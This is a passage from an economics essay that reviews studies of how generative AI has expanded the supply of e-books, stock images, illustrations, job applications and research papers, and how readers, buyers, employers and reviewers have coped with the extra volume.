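Authors publish what they like on Amazon, each reader chooses a few books from the millions there, and the rest stay on sale. Extra variants can therefore benefit a market like this more than an advertiser, who has to pick one slogan, but they can also leave each author with fewer sales.

### Why buyers can gain from unpredictable products

Caves's *Creative industries* (2000) is a standard source for the idea that nobody can reliably predict the quality of a book, song or film before it comes out. If so, publishers turn down many works that would have succeeded. Suppose a publisher can afford to print 100 of 1,000 manuscripts. If it chooses them with a ρ of 0.3, it will reject about seven of the ten best. With a ρ of 0.9, it would reject hardly any of the ten.

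When publishing becomes cheap, rejected authors can publish anyway, and readers get the seven missing books along with many bad ones. *Quality predictability and the welfare benefits from new products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) applies this reasoning to recorded music. Digital distribution led to the release of many more songs of unpredictable quality, and some turned out to be good.

Digital distribution did not itself make songs better or worse, but AI can change how good a book is as well as what it costs to produce. The benefit to readers therefore depends on the quality of the added books. Suppose a market has 1,000 new books a year, and AI adds 2,000 whose average quality is one standard deviation lower, with the same spread:

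| Quality | Existing books | Added books | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the old average | 500 | 317 | 63% |
| At least 1σ above it | 159 | 46 | 29% |
| At least 2σ above it | 23 | 3 | 12% |

Average quality falls by two thirds of a standard deviation, but there are more good books at every level. Most of the increase is in the middle of the range. If the added books had been as good as the existing ones, the increase would be 200% in every row.

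### Ten million e-books

*AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) studies what AI added to the supply of e-books on Amazon. Monthly releases were steady at about 100,000 until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Travel books peaked at nine times their 2022 level, while books on education and teaching did not increase.

The researchers ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It found almost no AI text in books from before 2023. The share of new books with AI text then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. This fits the growth in releases from 100,000 to 300,000 books a month. If AI accounted for the whole increase, two thirds of new books would contain AI text.

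Most of the AI books have few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books received about 61% fewer reader ratings than other books, after adjusting for age, category and month of release. Their average star rating was also lower (4.22 versus 4.46), although they cost less than half as much on average.

Much of this gap reflects who uses AI. New authors and authors whose earlier books had sold poorly were more likely to use it. In eight narrower categories, AI books from 2023 received 89% fewer ratings than other books, but only 35% fewer than books the same author published without AI. By 2025 the 89% gap had narrowed to 78%.

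The growth in releases changed the middle of the market more than the top, as in the example with 3,000 books. In categories that grew faster, the top 200 new books each month were used about as much as before, but books at a given rank further down were used more. The growth therefore did little for a reader looking for the most popular new thriller, but it gave someone who had already read the top 200 more decent books to choose from.

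### How much readers gained

Consumer surplus is the value buyers get from a purchase beyond what they pay. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate it with a nested logit model, a standard model of demand, inferring each book's appeal from how many people use it. The result depends on τ, a parameter between 0 and 1. The closer τ is to 1, the more new books take readers from each other rather than attract people who would otherwise have done something else.

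As long as new books are a small part of what people could spend their time on, the model's result is approximately

gain in consumer surplus = (1 ÷ (1 − a))^(1 − τ) − 1

where a is the share of all usage that goes to AI books. The researchers set τ at 0.443, based on their earlier work. Working backwards from their estimates gives the usage share that they imply:

| Year | Share of new books with AI text, reached during the year | Gain in consumer surplus | Implied share of usage |
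|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 2024 | 45% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 2025 | over 60% | 7.2% | 11.8% |

AI books made up more than half of new books in 2025 but got about an eighth of the usage. The gain for 2025 ranges from 3.2% to 9.8% with other plausible values of τ.

The same model implies a loss for human authors, which Reimers and Waldfogel do not report. If total usage rises by 7.2% and AI books take 11.8% of the new total, usage of the other books is about 5% lower than it would have been without AI. This loss follows from the model's assumptions, so it isn't independent evidence that authors lost readers.

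The gain for readers is also partly an assumption. In this kind of model, an extra book can never make readers worse off, because they find the books they like without searching. The model can therefore estimate the size of the gain, but it could not have shown a loss from clutter. The 7% is a share of the surplus from that year's new books. Readers can choose older books too, so the gain is a smaller share of the surplus they get from all books.

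The estimates have changed considerably between versions. The January 2026 version, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, did not yet use an AI detector and estimated that language models could eventually raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from NBER, which published the paper, puts the gain at about 5% for the actual increase in releases and 10% for the peak rate. The 7.2% estimate comes from the May version, which compared all new books with those that had no AI text.

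In the newest version, the researchers replaced "Quality" with "Usage" in the title and describe the gain as only modest. "Usage" is the better word, since they infer a book's appeal from how many people rated it. They also say more about authors who were already publishing before language models. These authors now release more books, but their output without AI has stayed stable, so AI-assisted books account for the increase.

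### More novels than revenue

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ask what happened to the other books on sale. They sampled 14,419 self-published novels in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. A large publisher gave them daily sales figures up to June 2026. They ran the full text of each novel through the AI detector Pangram and classed its AI text as substantial if Pangram flagged more than 25% of the passages. None of the books included a statement on whether they contained AI text.

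| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Sales figures here cover each book from any advance orders to 90 days after release. Books with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies each as books with none, and they made up only 10% of the best-selling 5% of books. But their share of total quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

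Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI has diluted the book market, meaning that the number of books grew faster than revenue and each book earned less. This argument matters in court because American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and one test is how the copying affects the market for the original works. In Kadrey v. Meta, a 2025 case about training AI on books, Judge Chhabria said that dilution could decide such disputes, but he found no evidence of it in that case.

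In the study's main comparison, the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by 54%. Much of this fall could come from the way the sample was built rather than from dilution. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so all of them were new at the start but most were old three years later, and old books usually sell less.

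Suppose one novel comes out every quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter, $50 in its second, $25 in its third, and so on. In the 13th quarter, 13 novels are on sale, but quarterly revenue has only doubled to $200. Revenue per novel has fallen by 85%, although each new novel earns as much as the one before it.

The comparison of launches is more convincing because it gives every book the same amount of time to sell. Revenue per selling book rose for books released in 2024, then fell below its 2023 level for those released in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025 it fell in six of eight genres, and in seven when only books with no detected AI text are counted, so the fall can't be due only to weak AI books lowering the average.

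The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text arrived last and was least common. Revenue per book rose by 35% among books in this genre with no AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as evidence that the falls in other genres were not part of a general trend. They may be right, but eight genres are too few to rule out other explanations, such as fantasy becoming more popular.

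In genres where more books were available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, the lead in sales share of books with no AI text over books with substantial AI text was also 8.5 percentage points smaller. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unfamiliar author, which may help AI books. Genres with many subscription books differ in other ways, and the researchers do not claim that subscriptions caused the smaller lead.

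### Why one study finds displacement and the other does not

The two studies can both be right about authors, because they measure different things.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | Random sample of all Amazon e-books from 2020 to 2025, plus every book in eight narrow categories | Self-published genre novels from 2023 to 2026 that reached a minimum sales rank |
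| Text checked | 1,000-word preview | Full text |
| Counted as AI | Any AI text in the preview | More than 25% of passages |
| Outcome for human authors | Number of books by authors active before 2023 | Revenue per book and share of sales for books with no AI text |
| Finding | Established authors publish more | Books earn less |

Suppose an author used to publish two novels a year that earned $5,000 each, and now publishes three that earn $3,500 each. Output has risen by 50%, so by the first measure AI has not displaced the author. Revenue per book has fallen by 30%, so by the second measure the market is diluted. The author's income has risen from $10,000 to $10,500, for 50% more finished work.

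Chakrabarty and colleagues also do not separate established authors from new ones. A book with no AI text may be its author's first. Perhaps the people who started writing without AI in 2025 were less experienced than those who started in 2023. Revenue per book without AI text could then fall even if no established author lost a sale.

The studies conflict more directly over how human-written books perform. Reimers and Waldfogel found that usage of these books stayed roughly constant, which seems hard to reconcile with falling revenue. One possible reason is that they average the logarithm of usage, while Chakrabarty and colleagues average dollars. For example, if nine novels sell 10 copies each and a tenth drops from 1,000 copies to 500, average sales fall by 46%, but averaging the logarithms gives a fall of only 7%. Lost sales among bestsellers would therefore affect Chakrabarty and colleagues'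 average much more than Reimers and Waldfogel's.

The two studies also sampled different books. Reimers and Waldfogel cover everything from cookbooks to test preparation, including a huge number of books that almost nobody buys. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded novels that never ranked better than 1.5 millionth in Amazon sales. This is one reason they found substantial AI text in only a fifth of their books, while Reimers and Waldfogel found some AI text in more than half of new releases. Another is that genre fiction has less AI text than travel or computer books.

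Neither study compares the market with one that AI did not enter. Tastes, prices and Amazon's recommendations also changed between 2023 and 2026, which could have affected some genres more than others. I put more weight on the finding that AI books have gained a real share of sales than on any estimate of how much human authors lost.

### Detector errors and sales ranks

Both studies rely on Pangram, so they would share its mistakes. Pangram found almost no AI text in the 9,923 sampled books from 2020 to 2022, when authors had little access to tools that could write it, and this is the best evidence for its accuracy. Missed AI text is harder to rule out. Both studies may well count a novelist as a human author if she has a model plan the plot or thoroughly rewrites a model's draft. AI text that starts in a later chapter may also fall outside the preview.

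A detector is more likely to raise a false alarm when it checks a whole book than when it checks a single passage. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pangram's reported false-positive rate is 0.04%. If that rate applied independently to each of 200 passages in a novel, about 8% of entirely human novels would have at least one flagged passage. Some of the books in the group with up to 25% AI text may therefore contain no AI text. Random errors would almost never push a human novel past 25%, but a detector that mistakes an author's style for AI writing could flag many passages in the same book.

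The choice of a 25% cutoff makes little difference to the main result. With a cutoff of 10%, AI books are 24.9% of titles and 16.1% of sales, and with a cutoff of 50% they are 15.0% of titles and 7.9% of sales. Sales per title are lower for books with more AI text.

Sales rank is a limited measure of quality. It depends mostly on recent sales, so a book that sold well two years ago can rank below a mediocre new one. A high rank can also make a book more visible and so increase its sales. Reimers and Waldfogel mainly use the number of ratings, which correlates strongly with sales, and check their results against sales ranks. Chakrabarty and colleagues have actual sales figures, but their "Top 25" for each genre ranks only the books in their sample, so the rising AI share of those places may differ from the AI share of Amazon's own bestseller lists.

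### A marketplace for stock images

Stock images are ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license for articles, websites and brochures. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large marketplace that announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI images if artists labeled them. Because the marketplace still banned AI images of real brands, the researchers had a group of similar markets closed to AI, which the book studies lack.

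The study treated each of 1,841 search terms as a market and used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose monthly uploads for "tennis ball" rise from 40 to 90, while uploads for a shoe brand rise from 40 to 45. Based on the brand's growth of 12.5%, "tennis ball" would probably have reached 45 without AI, so AI doubled its uploads.

Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives revised estimates. The 2025 percentages here are conversions from the logarithmic scale that the researchers used:

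| Change in markets open to AI | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Artists making images without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Images made without AI that sold | −32% | −28% |

(Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, gives increases of 78% in images and 39% in sales. These are the unconverted figures.)

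Total sales in the marketplace rose, so AI images added sales as well as replacing some sales of human images. But sales of images made without AI fell by a larger percentage than the number of those images, so each was less likely to sell. All images had the same fixed price, so artists could not compete by charging less.

Unlike the model for books, Goldberg and Lam's model includes the effort of searching, so many poor images could drive buyers away and shrink the market. The rise in sales suggests that this did not happen here, but the marketplace helped buyers by reviewing every submission for technical quality and originality, and by letting them filter results by whether an image used AI.

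Some artists seem to have left before the competition arrived. The marketplace announced the policy about six months before it took effect, and during those months the number of new images made without AI fell by about 14% relative to the brand markets. Artists may have expected competition or been angry at the policy, and either could explain the drop better than lost sales.

The researchers have changed their conclusion about variety. In 2025 they found that AI images increased variety, although the spread of new images around a market's earlier average rose by only about 6%. Goldberg now reports that AI images cluster heavily around similar characteristics, which may limit their value to buyers, and that artists working without AI have moved into niches. The clustering is closer to the sameness that laboratory studies found.

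The evidence on quality is also indirect. In the 2025 version, Goldberg and Lam trained a model on images from before the change to predict which would sell, and used its predictions to measure quality. A rise in this score means new images look more like those that used to sell. The score could underrate an original picture or overrate a generic one, as can the reward models in best-of-N experiments.

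The brand markets are also an imperfect comparison. Before the change, 82% of their new images sold, compared with 24% in the other markets. If artists moved from "tennis ball" to brand images to escape AI, uploads would also rise in the comparison group, and the study would overstate the loss. This is less of a concern because Goldberg and Lam got similar results when they gave more weight to brand markets whose images looked least like those in the markets open to AI.

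### Illustrators and comic artists

Pixiv is a Japanese website for sharing drawings in the style of anime and manga. In October 2022, the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. It was better suited to single illustrations than to comics, where a character has to look the same in every panel. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics.

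*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares illustrators with comic artists, who serve as the comparison group. It covers people who had posted before the launch, fewer than 0.5% of whom went on to use AI for most of their work. After the launch, illustrators posted 10.1% less relative to comic artists. The fall was 14.3% among illustrators who usually linked to sites where they earned money, and 9.4% among the rest.

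Most AI images came from newcomers. Illustrators who joined after the launch and mainly used AI posted about 15 works a month, while established illustrators posted 1.6. Viewers have limited attention, and illustrations received fewer bookmarks after the launch. Uploads and bookmarks both fell more for illustrators who drew characters that AI users also favored, such as those from a popular game. This supports the idea that direct competition contributed to the declines, since general discouragement about AI would probably have affected illustrators more evenly.

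The most exposed illustrators adapted by using fewer of the descriptive tags common on AI images and drawing characters from a wider range of series. For example, an illustrator who had drawn only Pokémon characters might add Naruto characters. The artists in Goldberg's study also moved into niches, so human work may become more varied even where AI images are similar.

The results cover only the first six months, and comic artists were also somewhat affected. Some comics were AI-generated, which would make the estimated effect on illustrators too small. If viewers tired of AI illustrations and turned to comics, the estimate would be too large. Kim and colleagues did not observe creators' incomes, so a drop in posting does not show that creators earned less.

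Illustrators and stock photographers cut back, while established authors published more. This may be because a buyer who needs a picture of a tennis ball rarely cares who took it, whereas many readers wait for the next book by a favorite author. Authors may also find AI easier to combine with their own work than illustrators do. On Pixiv, hardly any established creators switched to AI.

### What buyers' choices reveal

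Buyers of stock images could see which images used AI and still bought them, whereas readers of the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied did not have that information. Their purchases show that AI-written novels can attract paying readers, but not that those readers would have bought them knowing that AI wrote them. Some readers might have been put off because they suspected AI authorship.

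Readers also buy a book before reading most of it, so a sale may reflect the appeal of the cover, the description and the first pages. Star ratings come later and measure satisfaction better, but they come only from people who chose the book and bothered to rate it. A book whose few readers are all enthusiasts can have a higher average rating than a much better book with a wide audience.

Many books never get a proper test. About 41% of the e-books in Reimers and Waldfogel's main sample had no sales rank in April 2026, meaning no recent sales. Readers may never have come across these books, so the lack of sales doesn't show that they rejected them. The problem resembles testing a thousand slogans with enough traffic for ten, except that Amazon's readers are spread unevenly. A few books get thousands of readers while others, probably including some good ones, get none.

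A producer, though, can use the market as a cheap test of which books sell. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a report of one author who released more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per novel. Someone who can produce novels for very little money can publish them all and let readers find the hits, so they need less judgment about which manuscripts to publish.

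Such volume was unusual. Of 824 authors who released a novel with substantial AI text, only 311 published more per month afterwards. The author name that earned the most from such books had only eight of them, which took in $1.7 million before Amazon's share. The study doesn't show how much planning, editing or marketing went into these books, so it is unclear whether they succeeded through better judgment or better luck.

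Readers and prize juries also reward different books. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured the share of each novel made up of rare phrases that had already appeared in a handful of other books. This share averaged 41.6% in the 200 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, 37.2% in the 200 top-earning novels with no AI text, and 19.1% in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary awards. The measure does not establish copying, and originality of phrasing is only one part of literary quality. But a model trained on sales would select a different kind of book from one trained on prize juries' decisions.

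## Cases of reviewers and employers facing more submissions

Journal editors and employers can't control how much other people send them, whereas a marketer can stop generating slogans when there are too many to test. Writing one more paper or application now takes the sender very little effort, but somebody still has to read it.

Hempton (2026), in *AI and hiring*, says the financial firm Bronte used to interview everyone who had a reasonable claim to a job and sent a CV personalized in any way. Most interviews lasted five minutes. At that rate, interviewing 100 applicants takes about a day, and interviewing 1,000 takes two weeks.

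Some of the evidence comes from people describing the submissions they receive. An editor who hasn't seen an increase has little reason to write about it, so these accounts show how extra submissions cause trouble but not how often they do.

### Why effort was informative

Bronte's rule relied on personalization taking some effort. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an otherwise useless effort can reveal ability if able people find it easier than others do.

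Suppose a proposal tailored to a programming job raises an applicant's expected earnings by $3. A programmer who knows the subject can write one in five minutes, which costs $2 of their time. Someone who doesn't know it needs twenty minutes, which costs $8, so they send a standard text instead. The employer can then recognize the better programmer by the tailored proposal, even if its content isn't useful. Once a language model writes tailored proposals in seconds, both applicants send one and the employer learns nothing from it.

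### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this with 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. They had a language model grade how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18, and used click data to estimate which applications employers considered.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
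|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications considered per job | 12 | 17 |
| Value of one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Value of one point more tailoring | $9 | $3 |

The dollar values show how much a worker would have to lower their price to improve their chances by the same amount. The later values cover jobs posted after March 2024, and the values per point are calculated from the published estimates. The fall is steeper per point because proposals had come to differ more in how tailored they were.

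Employers read more applications than before, but a smaller share of those they received. Tailored proposals also stopped predicting whether the worker would complete the job successfully. Before ChatGPT, workers took only a minute and a half on average to read the job post and write a proposal, so even a small effort was informative.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. They estimated that tailoring had a correlation of 0.55 with ability, while reputation and other visible characteristics explained only 3% of the variation in ability, or a correlation of about 0.17. An employer who cares only about ability gains 0.90σ by choosing from 12 applicants at ρ = 0.55, and 0.31σ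 by choosing from 17 at ρ = 0.17. At ρ = 0.17, the gain would be less than 0.90σ even with a million applicants.

Employers lose little in the simulation, and workers as a group bear the loss. Wages fall by 5% because workers compete more on price, which roughly offsets the cost to employers of hiring less able people.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a tool for writing cover letters that the same platform gave to some paying members in April 2023. They compared workers with and without access, before and after the launch. The tool helped weaker writers most. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, as one would expect if employers can't tell which letters are AI-written. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores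 rose by 22%.

They found no change in overall hiring or wages. This doesn't rule out the shift that Galdin and Silbert simulated, because employers can hire the same number of people but choose weaker candidates. But the data cover only eight months, and tailoring still influenced callbacks somewhat, so the simulation is closer to a worst case than to a description of what happened.

Some effort may still be informative. When workers spent longer than usual editing an AI draft, they were more likely to get an offer. The editing may have improved the letter, or people may put more effort into applying for jobs that suit them.

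### Applicants without a record

Relying on reputation is hardest on people who don't have one yet. *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* (冷眸, 2026) summarizes a theoretical paper by Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy. In their model, applicants differ in experience and in how well they suit the job, and employers pay to evaluate them properly. As applications become less informative, employers rely more on experience, which most hurts applicants who suit the job but have none.

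For example, suppose a full evaluation costs $100 and finding a suitable person is worth $1,000. If the employer judges from an inexperienced applicant's letter that there is a 15% chance they are suitable, evaluating them is worth $150, so the employer does it. If the employer can learn nothing from letters and only 5% of inexperienced applicants are suitable, an evaluation is worth $50, so the employer doesn't evaluate anyone without experience.

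A cheap intermediate test can make evaluating applicants worthwhile again. If a $10 test passes every suitable applicant and a fifth of the others, 24% of applicants pass, and 21% of those who pass are suitable. Testing everyone and evaluating those who pass then earns the employer about $16 per applicant. This works only while applicants can't have a language model take the test for them.

### Polished writing in science

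Scientists also used to treat good writing as a sign of good work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from three repositories up to June 2024. After authors first used AI, their output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the repository, relative to similar authors who hadn't used it. The increase reached 89% among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who are more likely to be writing in a second language.

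More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or at a conference for papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Review scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research, although reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding like AI.

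Another weakness of the productivity estimates is that Kusumegi and colleagues date an author's adoption of AI from the first paper with signs of it, which is more likely to appear in a productive period. They acknowledge this and do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, expects the link between fluency and quality to weaken towards zero, and to reverse only if authors with weaker evidence use AI more. Fourie also points out that selection can improve when AI makes fluent prose easier to produce. Editors who judged papers by their English used to reject good studies by people who wrote it badly. If AI fixes the prose, editors can judge the research. This benefit could disappear if editors start to rely on famous names and universities, as Kusumegi and colleagues fear.

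Lemire (2026) reports in *Writing a paper is no longer a signal* that weekly submissions to the journal Lemire edits were low in the spring, then rose sharply to a peak of 112. A first look at 112 manuscripts takes 28 hours at 15 minutes each. Lemire could now produce an article every other day with AI agents, and expects the prestige of writing papers to vanish. Curing cancer will still be impressive, but an editor can't judge most manuscripts by that standard.

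### Twice as many papers at STOC

STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The public list for 2027 from STOC shows 1,665. If three members of its 99-person committee read each paper, the load rises from 24 papers per member to 50. (Outside reviewers do some of this work.)

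STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives similar figures for other conferences. Submissions to SODA rose by 50% in a year and those to ITCS by 66%. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000. The STOC committee worries about the volume of submissions and about mediocre papers. It also worries that speakers may be unable to answer basic questions at the conference, because AI makes it possible to solve an important open problem without understanding it.

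The committee therefore adopted several rules as experiments:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- An author must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, but must disclose how.

The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. It received more than 1,600 even with the rules, but nobody knows how many papers would have come without them. According to STOC's *Call for Papers*, authors will hear the decisions on February 1, 2027, so we don't yet know whether the rules improved the selection.

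### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Some selectors can check AI output with much less effort. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) by the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. Checking these proofs no longer depends on a referee having time to follow every step.

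OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a sign error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more. A proof checker rejects an argument with this kind of mistake, so whether a manuscript has been checked matters in practice.

The checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code. Gasarch (2026) notes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that someone must still check that this statement is the intended theorem. But comparing the two is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

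Understanding the proofs takes longer. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* the next day that hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If an expert needed a week to understand each result, they would need more than seven years to understand all 372. AI may also shorten that time, since Gasarch reports that a colleague got a more readable version of the Unique Games proof by asking Claude for one.

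A proof checker also can't determine which theorems matter. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects to asking what will happen to mathematics, because the question turns mathematicians into spectators. Braverman thinks they should decide for themselves which mathematics is worth doing and discussing. This is judgment in Hill's sense, and the people involved disagree about who should exercise it. A group of professional mathematicians complained that nobody had asked OpenAI for this work, while OpenAI said it welcomed their review.

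### Limits on how much people may send

Caps are easy to enforce, but they restrict only the people who submit the most. Suppose 1,000 authors submit one paper each and 50 submit ten each. A cap of five per author reduces the total from 1,500 to 1,250. If AI then brings in another 1,000 authors with one paper each, the cap doesn't block any of their papers.

ICLR allows established authors to submit up to 20 papers and people who have never published at a major conference in the field only one, but submissions still tripled. The limit on newcomers keeps them from submitting generated papers in bulk, but it also affects a talented newcomer who has two good papers.

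Amazon's limit is much looser. In September 2023 it restricted self-publishing authors to three new titles a day, the *Guardian* reported. This allows more than 1,000 books a year, so the romance author with 200 novels in a year would have been well within it. The limit may have stopped some people from uploading thousands of titles, but the share of new e-books with AI text kept rising in 2024 and 2025 in Reimers and Waldfogel's data.

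Another kind of cap limits what selectors consider instead of what people produce. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a proposal by theoretical computer scientists that hiring committees consider any works a candidate has from before July 2026, but at most three from then on. A candidate would then gain little from a 40th paper unless it was among their best three. Committees would also test candidates' understanding more thoroughly, for example through a blackboard talk.

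*The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* says that German and Dutch research funders already judge applicants on a few chosen publications, and that every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers. But only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did so. Limiting the number of papers also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them carefully. As a department chair, Fortnow asked candidates for a single paper and was not sure that someone always read it.

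### Costs that fall on the sender

A cost deters people who have little chance of success. If acceptance is worth $1,000, submitting is worth $300 to an author with a 30% chance and $20 to one with a 2% chance. Making a video that takes five hours, at $30 an hour, costs $150, so it is worthwhile only for the author with the 30% chance. Making a video is also easier for somebody who understands the paper, whereas a $150 fee is the same for everyone, so the video can work as a signal in Spence's sense.

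Watching all 1,665 videos would take the committee about 700 hours, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch them. Reviewers may still reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. An author has to give the talk, although AI may help to prepare it. A good performer could probably learn to present a proof they don't understand, and a shy author who fully understands the proof might present it badly. An interview with follow-up questions would be harder to rehearse but would take up the committee's time.

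arXiv, the main preprint repository in mathematics and computer science, uses penalties instead. According to The Next Web, it will ban researchers for a year if they submit AI-written papers that they didn't bother to read. The rule should catch people who leave obvious traces, but not those who remove them. First-time submitters also need an endorsement from an established author, which is easy for a student in a large department and harder for an outsider.

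### Who or what wrote it

NeurIPS (2026), another machine-learning conference, requires authors who submit to its opinion-paper track to attest that people wrote the paper and used AI only for minor changes such as copy-editing. It can reject papers that break this rule without reviewing them.

Rules like this depend on honest answers. Fortnow expects authors to word their disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once committees use them to judge people. Recommendation letters have a similar problem because many now appear to be AI-written. One reader of Fortnow's blog would assume that the writer of such a letter didn't think much of the candidate. That assumption is unfair to a candidate whose referee used AI only to save time.

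Without reliable disclosure, readers guess whether a book was written by AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model judged that the reviewer suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of them. The share was about 3% across all other categories and 35.1% for books about generative AI, though the latter is only 13 of 37 reviews.

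Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as chatbot responses left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Dibia cites experiments in which people did little better than chance at recognizing AI text, though frequent users of language models can be good at it. So some authors who didn't use AI are probably getting complaints about it.

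Star ratings can hide readers' suspicions that a book contains AI text. The book that attracted the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. Dibia selected prominent negative reviews of bestsellers, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary readers suspect AI use or how many books contain AI text.

### Automated screening

Only automation increases how much a selector can read. Fortnow notes that many companies already use AI to initially screen job applicants, and some use it for the first interview. Fortnow thinks AI would read applications more thoroughly than professors do, especially applications from less familiar universities, and could ask candidates about their research. This could help people who are excluded when selectors rely on reputation, but Fortnow suspects that departments would be uneasy about it.

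STOC lets reviewers use language models to check proofs and earlier literature, but expects the reviewers to evaluate the papers themselves. This seems sensible for now, because even the best model in *TASTE* often disagreed with researchers. A committee that gave every paper to the same model would also repeat that model's mistakes across all 1,665 of them.

Authors can use the same tools. STOC 2026 offered authors an automated review before they submitted, which can help them catch errors. But if reviewers rely on a similar model, authors can keep revising until the model finds no more problems, and a favorable automated review will then be weaker evidence of the paper's quality.

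## Pay, demand and skill among experts

If cheap drafts make expert judgment more valuable, clients may be paying more for it. There is little evidence on this, because job titles and platform categories rarely separate people who make things from people who choose among them. A freelance designer's rate, for example, covers sketching, picking the best sketch and dealing with the client. Most studies therefore measure demand for different kinds of work. Many use data from freelance platforms, where clients can change what they buy within weeks.

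### Bigger projects at almost the same hourly rate

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) studies job posts on Upwork, a large freelance platform. The researchers work for Upwork and OpenAI. They count a post as AI-related if it asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or involves improving AI output. Compared with other posts for the same kind of work in the same month, AI-related posts offered about 52% more for fixed-price projects but only about 1.5% more per hour.

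The bigger budgets seem to pay mostly for more work. Freelancers on hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days if the job was AI-related. If fixed-price projects also take 41% more hours, a 52% higher budget raises pay per hour by only 8%. Chin and colleagues suggest that clients may be exploring more alternatives and refining them for longer. That would fit the idea that making drafts easier to produce creates more work for the people who choose among them, but the data don't show what freelancers did with the extra hours.

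American job advertisements show a much larger premium. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) estimates that jobs requiring AI skills paid almost 30% more by the end of 2025. But this premium is for knowing about AI, and people can know about AI without being good at choosing slogans.

The mix of work on Upwork has also changed. The last column is calculated from the shares that Chin and colleagues report:

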